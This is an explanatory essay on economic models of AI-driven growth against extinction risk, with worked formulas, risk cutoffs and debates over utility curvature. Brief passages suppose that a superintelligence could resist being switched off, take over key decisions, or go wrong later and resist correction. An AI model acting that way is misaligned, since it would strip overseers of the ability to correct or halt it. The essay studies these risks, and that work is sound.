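# Growth versus existential risk: economic models of how fast AI development should go and when it should stop

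## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Economists build models of growth and existential risk to work out how fast a society should develop a technology that could make it far richer but could also destroy it. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines the catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero, and most of the models treat it as extinction. Earlier work considered nuclear war, pollution and engineered viruses. Since 2023, economists have applied the same methods to advanced artificial intelligence.

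In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones describes AI as a technology that could raise living standards more than electricity did and could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Delay therefore deprives people of income and perhaps medicine, while haste may raise the chance of human extinction. Jones adds that the benefits and dangers are linked, because an AI powerful enough to transform the economy is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. Anyone who dismisses the danger because they think AI will never be that capable should also expect smaller economic gains.

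The case for faster growth starts with new ideas, which growth theorists credit for the long rise in incomes. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. Ideas come from researchers, who are scarce and take decades to train, but software can be copied. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones on starting a million copies of one program and having "a million really, really smart researchers". If machines did all the research, their ideas could raise output, and the extra output could fund more machines, which would find more ideas. At 10 percent growth a year, a rate that Jones uses as an optimistic case, incomes would double every seven years.

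AI may not accelerate economic growth. Jones (2025) points out in his lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that 150 years of automation, from engines to the internet, did not accelerate it. Any tasks that still need people hold back the rest.

One danger is a misaligned superintelligence. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or humanity did not intend. People can usually correct a faulty machine because they understand it better than it understands them. A misaligned superintelligence would have that advantage over people, and a conflict with it over resources or control could end in human extinction. Jones also lists the more familiar danger that someone uses AI to design a lethal virus, which could happen even if the AI itself had no bad goals.

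### Weighing a gamble for everyone

Economists usually assume the decision is made by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximise a stated measure of welfare. The measure is often the sum of everyone's welfare. If a project adds 3 units of welfare to each of ten people and takes 20 from an eleventh, the planner goes ahead because the total rises by 10. No real government works like this, but the planner's choices, free of lobbying and rivalry, provide a benchmark for judging what companies and states do.

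Since nobody knows whether AI will go well, the planner maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Suppose that life as it is now scores 10 and life with a successful superintelligence scores 12. With a 10 percent chance of extinction, going ahead has an expected utility of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than 10, so the planner goes ahead. With a 20 percent chance it is 9.6, so the planner declines. The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of extinction the planner will accept, which here is 1 − 10/12, or about 17 percent.

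For this kind of planner, the certain death of a tenth of the population is as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Jones notes that many people feel the chance of extinction is worse, and that a model built on their view could have a lower cutoff.

Everything now turns on how much better than 10 the good outcome can be, and that depends on the curvature of utility, written γ (gamma): how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. The standard formula for the utility of consuming an amount c is

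u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

with ū + log c in its place when γ = 1. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2. The gap looks modest, but it changes what unlimited wealth is worth. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1) each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, without end. At γ = 2 the first doubling from today's level adds 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and all the doublings there could ever be add no more than 1. Above γ = 1, utility has a ceiling, and that ceiling is ū.

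### What a year of life is worth

Economists set ū using the value of a statistical life, which measures how people trade money against the risk of death. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The EPA stresses that this does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The value in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has risen with prices and real incomes, from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025.

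Jones starts from $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes $250,000 a year. Average consumption in his calibration is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. In symbols the value of a year of life is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Dividing by u′(c) turns utility into dollars, and dividing by c turns dollars into years of consumption.

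This ratio rises as people get richer. If consumption doubles, v goes from 6 to about 6.7 under logarithmic utility and to 13 at γ = 2. In the second case, the richer society would want far more in return for running the same risk.

The evidence behind these numbers comes from small risks. The EPA says that its regulations typically change a person's yearly risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000, whereas the AI models involve extinction risks of several percent and sometimes much more. The models rely on the assumed shape of the utility curve to extrapolate from small risks to large ones, which is one reason their results vary so much with γ.

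### Risk and welfare over time

For a danger that recurs, the hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At 1 percent a year for 40 years, the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. The total is less than 40 percent because each year's 1 percent applies only if the world has lasted until then. Any hazard rate above zero that never fell would eventually make catastrophe certain.

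The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later welfare counts for less than present welfare. At 1 percent, a good year a century from now counts for 37 percent of a good year today, and an endless run of equally good years is worth 100 times as much as one good year today. At 2 percent, it is worth only 50 times as much. Extinction would eliminate all of this future value, so a planner who uses a lower discount rate counts it as a larger loss.

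Whether faster development adds to the danger depends on the source of the risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Suppose that existing weapons carry a 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year until some later invention makes them harmless. The total risk is 9.5 percent if the invention takes a century and 4.9 percent if it takes fifty years, so faster progress is safer in this case. Transition risk comes from the step to a new technology. If switching on the first superintelligence carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, that chance is the same whether it happens in ten years or in fifty, unless people use the extra time to make the step safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize much of the recent literature for treating stagnation as perfectly safe, which leaves out state risk.

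### From health spending to superintelligence

The idea that safety becomes more valuable as people grow richer came into this literature from research on health spending. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) seeks to explain why health rose from 5.2 percent of Americans' total spending in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In its basic model, lifetime utility is the number of years a person expects to live multiplied by the utility of each year. A third car adds little utility to each year for someone who already owns two, while an extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, which is higher for a richer person. A planner therefore shifts spending towards health as incomes rise. That makes health a luxury good, meaning that spending on it grows faster than income. Hall and Jones projected that the optimal share would probably pass 30 percent by the middle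 of this century.

In Hall and Jones's model, the optimal health share would stop rising if medicine could no longer extend life, however rich people became. A sceptic could attribute the observed increase to expensive new treatments and wasteful insurance. Hall and Jones reply that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists, and that the share has risen in virtually every advanced country, despite very different payment systems.

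Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, turned the same reasoning on economic growth itself. He begins with a model that he calls Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research. With a small probability π the research kills that generation; otherwise it raises consumption by a fraction g. To a close approximation, research is worth doing when

g > (π / (1−π)) × v(c).

If g is 2 percent and v is 6, its value today, a generation should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 300. If consumption then doubles and γ = 2, v rises to 13 and the limit falls to about 1 in 650. At an actual risk of 1 in 500, the poorer generation would do the research and the richer one would stop. Under logarithmic utility, the richer generation would also continue, but its descendants would eventually stop. Growth can continue forever only if γ is below 1, because v then doesn't rise without limit as consumption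 grows.

Research also saves lives, which the roulette model leaves out. In a fuller version, Jones lets scientists choose between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that reduce mortality. Consumption growth then slows but never stops. In one illustration, it falls from 4 percent a year to 1 percent. Jones gives some evidence of a shift toward life-saving research in a summary of his work for the National Bureau of Economic Research, where he reports that the health-related share of American research and development rose from around 7 percent in 1960 to more than 25 percent in 2006. He calls the data far from perfect, and although the rise fits his theory, it could have other causes, such as the way the United States pays for medicine.

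In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this framework to existential risk, which in his model grows with consumption and shrinks with spending on safety. Jones's 2023 paper kept the utility function and the value of life from the earlier work and applied them to the risk of extinction by AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) sets out scenarios that range from human extinction to a world of abundance. In May 2026 an Australian minister urged economists to consider extinction risk, with advanced AI as his first case, in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). The question became practical later that year, when the heads of leading AI laboratories, who have some power over the speed of development, called for slower progress.

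### Four decisions under one name

People who argue about "slowing down AI" are often arguing about different decisions:

1. Whether ever to build superintelligence. The answer is yes if the risk can at some point be brought below the planner's cutoff at a tolerable cost.
2. When to launch it. The date matters because the risk may fall while people wait.
3. How fast to advance on the way there. The speed affects how long the world spends exposed to each danger, and how much time researchers have to notice harm.
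4. How much to spend on safety, in money, researchers and computing power that could have gone into making the systems more capable.

The answers can point in different directions. Suppose the planner with the 17 percent cutoff faces a 20 percent risk from launching today, and safety progress, the rate at which research and testing lower the probability of catastrophe, is one percentage point a year. The planner would reject both launching now and a permanent ban. After four years the risk is 16 percent and launching is better than never launching, but waiting a fifth year may be better still if one more point of safety is worth more than a year of lost benefits. A larger safety budget might reduce the risk to 16 percent in two years. Jones says something similar about his own calculations. It may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and his comparison of going ahead with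 not going ahead applies only then.

An early draft by Jones (2010), also entitled *Life and Growth*, compares the choice of how fast to grow to driving a car, either slowly and safely or fast and recklessly. The comparison works only if a parked car is safe. If there is state risk, a society that slows down may spend longer exposed to danger.

Policy proposals differ along the same lines. A stop is a permanent halt and concerns whether to build at all. A pause is a deliberate, temporary halt to improving frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and it mainly moves the launch date. Pacing means holding frontier progress below full speed by rule or agreement without halting it.

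## How long to run a risky technology that speeds up growth

In Jones's first model, a planner can switch on an AI, use it for some years and then switch it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a fast rate g, and the AI may kill everyone at a hazard rate δ (delta). The planner chooses only T, the number of years to run it. Jones circulated the model as a working paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

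### The rule for switching off

After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at the moment of decision. Survivors then consume the same amount c forever. If there are N people and the planner discounts the future at rate ρ, an endless stream of utility u(c) is worth u(c)/ρ per person, so expected welfare is

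EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

A longer run makes survivors richer but makes survival less likely. The best T is where the derivative of EU with respect to T is zero, which happens when

g × c × u′(c) = δ × u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule

v(c*) = g/δ,

where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c) is, as before, the value of a year of life, and c* is the level of consumption at which the planner switches the AI off.

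Suppose that g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and v is 6, meaning that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner keeps going. But v rises as people get richer, and once it reaches 10, the expected loss from another year equals the gain.

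Neither the population N nor the discount rate ρ appears in the rule. A larger population raises the gain from growth and the loss from extinction in the same proportion. Caring more about the distant future also raises both by the same factor, because the extra consumption lasts forever. According to the summary of Jones's lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton seminar series, the intuition is that the planner uses AI until the value of the lives lost at the margin exceeds the gain from growth.

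### Solving it by hand

Jones's starting value of 6 for v is roughly the ratio of $250,000 for a year of life to $40,000 of consumption. It is based on a value of a statistical life of $10 million, which is about what American policymakers use, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*

Set today's consumption to 1. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v(c) = ū + log c, so ū has to be 6 for v to be 6 today. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the ratio g/δ is 10, and the planner stops when

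6 + log c = 10.

So log c is 4 and c is e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent growth a year, reaching that level takes 40 years. The planner accepts a 33 percent risk of human extinction over that time in return for a 67 percent chance of a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, Jones notes that American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

Now take γ = 2. The formula becomes v(c) = ūc − 1, so ū has to be 7, and the planner stops when

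7c − 1 = 10.

That makes c equal to 11/7, or 1.57. Consumption rises by 57 percent, which takes only 4.5 years, and the extinction risk is 4 percent. Jones's results for δ = 1% are:

| Curvature γ | Final consumption (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent, the ratio g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6 times annual consumption, so the risk from the first year of AI would be equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption, while the gain would be only 10 percent. The planner therefore never switches it on. This holds for every γ in the table, because Jones chooses ū so that v equals 6 today in each case. The break-even hazard rate is 10%/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

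The logarithmic planner's run shortens quickly as δ rises toward that point, from 40 years at δ = 1% to 20 years at 1.25% and less than seven at 1.5%.

### Why the ceiling on utility matters so much

With γ = 2, life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. A 55-fold rise in consumption brings utility to 6.98. Multiplying by the 67 percent chance of survival gives an expected utility of 4.7, well below the 6 from leaving AI alone. Under logarithmic utility, the same gamble brings utility to 10, or 6.7 in expectation, so it's worth taking.

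Even the optimal plan gains very little when γ is 2. Running AI for 4.5 years gives an expected utility of about 6.08, compared with 6 for not running it at all.

Faster growth makes the contrast starker. In *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post that explains and extends Jones's paper for effective altruists, Houlden considers an AI with 30 percent growth and a 1 percent hazard rate, which the planner should run until a year of life is worth 30 years of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, that takes 80 years. There would be a 45 percent chance that anyone survived, and survivors would be about 26 billion times richer than people today. With γ = 2, the planner stops after five years, at a total risk of 5 percent.

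With γ = 2 and v = 6, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever g and δ are. With γ = 1, it can approach 63 percent. Growiec and Prettner find a similar pattern in a different model, where the danger grows as consumption rises. When curvature is above 1, their planner accepts very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When it is 1 or lower, the planner accepts far more, especially if growth is fast.

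### What the evidence supports

One source of evidence on whether γ is closer to 1 or to 2 is how people handle financial risk. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, pooled 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies, which mostly infer it from how consumption moves with the returns on savings and investments. Researchers and journals tend to favour large, statistically significant estimates. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues get a mean of 1 for studies in economics and 2 to 7 for studies in finance. The correction cuts the averages about sevenfold. The journal version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), has the same corrected figures.

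Elminejad and colleagues advise against reading a mean of 1 as an endorsement of logarithmic utility. In the standard formula, γ measures both how much people dislike gambles and how much they dislike having more to consume in some years than in others. An earlier meta-analysis by Havranek, on the second of these, implies a γ of about 3, so no single number fits both. Jones's first model contains a gamble and no trade-off between years, so the estimates of risk aversion are probably more relevant here, and in economics they are the lower of the two.

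The value of a statistical life provides a separate test of γ. Under Jones's formula, when consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of a statistical life should rise by γ + 1/v percent, which economists call the income elasticity. At v = 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 for γ = 1 and 2.2 for γ = 2. Kaplow (2005), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, pointed out that high risk aversion implies an equally high elasticity, whereas estimates from labour and product markets were only 0.5 to 0.6. Even a γ below 1 is hard to reconcile with those estimates.

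Later estimates depend heavily on the method. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reports that comparisons across people or across studies mostly give elasticities between 0.5 and 1. Two earlier projects that followed one population over time found much higher elasticities of 1.5 to 2 for the United States between 1940 and 1980, and 3 for the Chinese city of Chengdu between 2005 and 2016. Taken at face value, these imply a γ between 1.3 and 2.8.

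Hammitt and colleagues then tried to explain the high estimates, using data from Taiwan between 1982 and 1997. For each year, they estimated how much more workers earned in industries with more fatal accidents. The implied value of a statistical life rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60 percent, which suggests an elasticity of at least 2. But workers choose their jobs, and that choice affects the observed trade-off between pay and danger. After adjusting for this, they put the elasticity between 0.65 and 0.91. They think the American estimate has the same problem. The Chengdu estimate doesn't, because it comes from surveys that asked people directly what they would pay for safety, but it covers only one city over 11 years.

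AI-driven growth would make whole societies richer over time, so studies that track changes over time are more relevant here, but they are also the scarcest and least settled. The finance estimates support a γ of 2 or more, as does the rising share of income that rich countries spend on health, which Hall and Jones explain with preferences of this kind. On balance, γ = 2 is defensible, but the data fit a value near 1 at least as well. None of these studies covers a rise in consumption close to 55-fold.

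Low values of γ also lead to advice that few people would accept, which is a reason besides the data to be wary of them. If γ is 0.6, roughly what the adjusted Taiwanese figures imply, then with g = 10% and δ = 1% the planner would never want to switch the AI off, because expected utility keeps growing even as the chance of survival falls towards zero.

Another worry is that the ceiling on utility may move. In slides from March 2026, Trammell and Jones argue that money buys limited utility from a fixed set of goods and that new goods are central to making life better. Their example is Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous fortune. In *When GDP Misleads* (2026), they infer the growth of lifetime utility from the growth of the value of a statistical life. They estimate that Americans' lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the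 standard formula with a fixed ū implies roughly a doubling. But their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate. If the right rate is 4 percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the same method implies that lifetime utility fell by more than half.

A planner who holds ū, the ceiling on utility, fixed may be too cautious if AI mainly brings things that money can't buy today. Suppose that new products raised ū from 7 to 10 (an invented figure) while consumption grew by 57 percent. With γ = 2, utility would be 9.4 instead of 6.4, and the highest extinction risk worth taking would rise from about 6 percent to 36 percent.

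### The other assumptions

Jones says that his two values for δ are "completely made up" and that the real uncertainty surely includes both. This is a serious limitation, because raising δ from 1 to 2 percent changes the answer from running the AI for up to 40 years to never starting it.

The value of v matters nearly as much. In the logarithmic case with δ = 1%, each extra unit of v today shortens the run by ten years, so a starting value of 8 would halve it and a value of 10 would rule AI out. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* that published VSL estimates diverge widely and that taking their median gives a false impression of scientific consensus. The estimate of v also depends on Jones dividing the $10 million evenly over 40 years. If people discount their own future at 3 percent a year, the same $10 million implies about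 $430,000 for each year of life, and v is nearly 11.

Letting the growth and the risk build up year by year, instead of arriving all at once, would not by itself change when the planner stops, even though the all-at-once assumption looks like the most artificial one. The planner would still compare a permanent gain of g with a chance δ of losing everything. Allowing for growth without AI would change the answer. Jones's model assumes that the economy does not grow once the AI is off, which makes AI look better than it should, since incomes in the United States have grown by about 2 percent a year without it.

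Houlden adds 2 percent ordinary growth to Jones's model and spreads the risk over time. With γ just above 1, the optimal run falls from 37 years to 15, because AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction also destroys the gains people would have made without AI. The discount rate, ρ, also matters again. Under logarithmic utility, with g = 10% and δ = 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 8 − 0.02/ρ. At a discount rate of 4 percent, that threshold is 7.5, which allows 15 years of AI. At 1 percent, it is 6, which is v's starting value, so the planner never begins. The large gamble in Jones's logarithmic case therefore requires either no ordinary growth or a fairly impatient planner.

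Jones also assumes that the AI can be switched off, that the danger then disappears and that people keep their gains. If a superintelligence could resist being switched off, or if an economy 55 times larger depended on it, society could not really choose T, and the decision would be more like a single gamble on whether to build the AI at all. The first model also leaves out medical benefits, which would directly offset the lives at risk.

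The utility of death can be set at zero or any other baseline, because the planner only cares about how much better life is than death. But with γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the formula implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead. That is absurd, and it suggests that one curve fitted to average Americans can't describe everyone. Under logarithmic utility, the threshold is only about $100 a year.

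### Why rich and poor would choose differently

Above that threshold, the model predicts that people who consume less will want to run the AI for longer. Suppose that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year, with δ = 1% and γ = 2. Everyone then wants to stop once their own consumption reaches about $63,000 a year. Someone who lives on $20,000 a year would run the AI for 11 years, at an extinction risk of 11 percent, while someone who lives on $80,000 is already past the stopping point and wouldn't run it at all.

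Doubling the danger to δ = 2% lowers the stopping point to about $34,000. The average American would now refuse to run the AI, but the person on $20,000 would still want to run it for five years. At this level of danger, high curvature makes the poorer person more willing to accept the risk, because extra consumption is worth so much more to them. Under logarithmic utility, they would refuse too. At δ = 1% and under logarithmic utility, the poorer person would run the AI for 47 years and the richer one for 33.

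In an interview with SIEPR, Jones infers that poor countries may be more willing than the United States to risk AI running amok, provided that it brings them large gains in living standards. Nothing guarantees that the growth would reach them, but the risk certainly would. Extinction can't be confined to the people who accepted the gamble, so there has to be one T for everyone. The model doesn't settle the ethical question of whether the planner should give extra weight to the poor when choosing it.

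Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, although their wealth should make them more cautious. At δ = 1%, even someone with logarithmic utility would want no AI once they consumed more than about $2.2 million a year. A very rich founder who wants to press ahead must have an unusually low γ, expect to gain much more than 10 percent a year, or believe the danger is smaller.

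## How large a one-time extinction risk is worth taking

In Jones's second model, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI and can't shut it off later. If the planner adopts it, everyone dies immediately with probability δ, which is now a one-time probability instead of a yearly rate. Otherwise consumption grows faster from then on, and people may also live longer. Jones solves for the highest δ the planner should accept, so he doesn't have to guess how dangerous AI is, and readers can compare the answer with their own estimate.

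Welfare, written U, is the utility of everyone alive at each date, discounted and added up over the whole future. The planner adopts AI if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is larger than U(without AI), so the risk cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

The planner discounts the future at a rate ρ. Births at a rate b add people who will enjoy the future and deaths at a rate m remove them, so the effective discount rate is ρ − b + m. Jones sets ρ − b and m at 1 percent each, for a total of 2 percent. People of every age have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. A year of life is again worth six years of consumption.

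### What infinite wealth is worth

The most optimistic assumption about growth is a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite. If it happens on the first day and γ = 2, utility rises permanently from today's level of 6 to its upper bound of 7. At an effective discount rate of 2 percent, this stream of utility is worth 7/0.02 = 350.

Without AI, utility starts at 6 and approaches 7 as the economy grows. The gap of 1 shrinks by 2 percent a year and is discounted by another 2 percent a year, so it reduces welfare by 1/0.04 = 25. A utility of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350, so welfare without AI is 350 − 25 = 325, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent. The planner would therefore reject an 8 percent chance of extinction even in exchange for infinite wealth for everyone.

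When AI doesn't affect mortality, Jones's general formula for a singularity is

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g₀/r),

where g₀ is ordinary growth and r is the effective discount rate. Here it gives 1/7 × 1/2. The 1/7 is there because the average American already has six-sevenths of all the utility that consumption can provide. The 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining benefit anyway. If the economy stagnated without AI, the cutoff would be 14 percent.

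An AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year provides two-thirds of the benefit of a singularity, and the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9 percent. Jones told SIEPR that 10 percent growth "would be just as good as a singularity", since everyone would end up as rich as Bill Gates. His claim is roughly right at γ = 2 but not near γ = 1, where the cutoff is 35 percent for 10 percent growth and 93 percent for a singularity.

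If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, and infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Any chance of survival then makes expected utility with AI infinite, while welfare without AI is finite. The planner would therefore accept any extinction risk below 100 percent. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. The same worry applies when γ is just above 1. At γ = 1.01, the ceiling is nearly 18 times today's utility, so the cutoff for a singularity is still 93 percent.

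The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, gives another reason to avoid logarithmic utility. Investors who follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule equivalent to logarithmic utility, end up with very risky portfolios, possibly because the rule is so sensitive to mistaken probabilities. Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI could easily be mistaken.

### Longer lives

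Jones then supposes that AI also halves mortality, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, so that life expectancy doubles to 200 years. His cutoffs are:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2, the medical gains make the cutoff about six times as high. They lower the effective discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a constant utility of 7 has a present value of 467 instead of 350. The extra growth contributes very little, since the cutoff would still be 26 percent if AI halved mortality and left growth at 2 percent.

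Jones explains this by saying that mortality gains are "in the same units" as existential risk. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but extra years of life don't, as with health spending in Hall and Jones's model. If people face an ordinary death rate of m and an extinction hazard of δ, each person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two. An AI that added 0.3 percentage points of extinction hazard and removed 0.5 points of ordinary mortality would make each person safer, even if it made nobody richer.

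A life expectancy of 200 years is a lot to assume, but smaller gains also raise the cutoff. If AI cut mortality by a tenth, life expectancy would rise from 100 to 111 years, and the cutoff at γ = 2 would double to 9.7 percent. Delay lowers the cutoff only moderately. If AI halved mortality 20 years after adoption rather than immediately, the cutoff would be about 23 percent instead of 29.

A more basic objection is that mortality and extinction risk may be equivalent for an individual but are not for humanity. If 1 percent of people die each year and births replace them, the population survives, whereas a 1 percent annual extinction risk has a 63 percent chance of wiping it out within a century. In a separate study of extinction risk and impatience, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people can hedge against individual mortality by having children, partly or fully depending on the setup,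 but have no comparable hedge against extinction. If they are right, cutting mortality by one percentage point doesn't make up for adding one percentage point of extinction risk, and Jones's cutoffs with medical gains are too high.

In Jones's model the difference disappears because births are proportional to the population, so each death also removes all the descendants that person would have had. This assumption matters even more when the planner cares about the distant future.

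### More patience, and more people

Without medical gains, a planner who discounts the future less accepts less extinction risk. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1 percent to −0.45 percent, which reduces the effective discount rate to 0.55 percent. At γ = 2, the cutoff for a singularity falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the effective rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, because the planner would be risking an infinite future for a finite gain.

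With mortality halved, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 percent to 91 percent. The effective discount rate is now 0.55 percent without AI, which makes a constant utility worth 182 times its yearly amount, and 0.05 percent with AI, which makes it worth 2,000 times. A patient planner loses more if the future is lost, but the future with AI has become so much more valuable that even a very large extinction risk is worth taking.

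Most of that extra value comes from additional people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 500 years, there would be 12 times as many people as without AI.

Jones tries to show that this isn't essential. In a second example, the same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed span, and nobody discounts the future. Doubling the lifespan doubles the population, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent, which is still very high but well below 91 percent.

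Houlden describes a version of the model that separates people's impatience about their own lives from the planner's discounting of later generations. If people discount their own future at 1 percent a year and face 1 percent annual mortality, a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years of present utility. Halving mortality raises that to 67, so the cutoff is 1 − 50/67, or 25 percent. If AI doesn't change the number of births and utility is already close to its ceiling, the planner's discount rate hardly matters. Larger gains in lifespan raise the cutoff, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at 97 percent.

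People might also have fewer children as they live longer. If births fell just enough to keep population growth unchanged, longer lives would add no value in Jones's original formula, and the cutoff with 10 percent growth would go back to 4.9 percent. His planner adds up the utility of whoever is alive at each date, so it is indifferent between one person living for 200 years and two people living for 100 years each, one after the other. Most people would probably prefer the longer life for themselves. The high cutoffs therefore depend on how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, which is an ethical question.

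harsimony tests this directly. An AI that doubled lifespans would surely affect the birth rate too, so harsimony replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth that AI can raise. If AI raises it from 1 to 2 percent a year, the cutoff is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's original model. Still faster population growth brings the cutoff to 100 percent once it equals the planner's discount rate. Beyond that point welfare is infinite and the formula gives acceptable risks above 100 percent, which are meaningless. A planner who values every additional person equally runs into the same problem with infinite populations as a planner with γ ≤ 1 does with infinite consumption.

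The problem is worse if the gamble is repeated. A society that accepted a 29 percent risk five times would have an 18 percent chance of surviving. harsimony therefore tries two variants in which additional people count for less as the population grows. Making welfare proportional to the logarithm of population gives a cutoff of 36 percent, while a more sharply curved function gives 8 percent.

The 36 percent cutoff is unreliable because harsimony simplifies the mathematics by setting today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. The planner therefore puts no value on the people alive now and counts only the lost future growth if they are killed. With eight billion people, a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 2, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 10 percent for a singularity, close to the 8 percent from the second variant, which does use today's population. Very high cutoffs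 therefore require a planner who values extra people at close to the full rate, or one who gives separate weight to how long each person lives.

### A planner who almost always declines

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability that AI ends humanity. They consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and they break the danger into four probabilities:

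- p₁, that such an AI arrives
- p₂, that it takes over the main decisions
- p₃, that it is misaligned when it does
- p₄, that an AI which starts out aligned goes wrong later and resists correction

Putting these together gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. Someone who is certain that the AI will arrive but thinks a takeover is unlikely can get nearly the same p(doom) while expecting a very different economy. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so instead of predicting p(doom) they ask, as Jones does, how high a p(doom) a planner should accept.

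The fourth probability is their main addition to Jones's one-time risk. An AI might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water or oxygen, and do no harm until a new technology lets the AI stop providing what was left out. The side effects of rapid growth might build up after the AI's goals have become fixed. Or the AI might stop working long after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

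In their calculations, growth is 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 percent with one. They argue that growth this fast requires a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. With their baseline of 30 percent growth, a 3 percent discount rate and γ = 1.5, the planner should build the AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner should build it only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. If the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never build it.

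These answers also depend heavily on γ. For immediate extinction, the cutoff is about 0.001 percent at γ = 2 and 45 percent under logarithmic utility. At γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, even without a singularity, because 30 percent growth makes utility grow faster than the discount rate, so total welfare is infinite.

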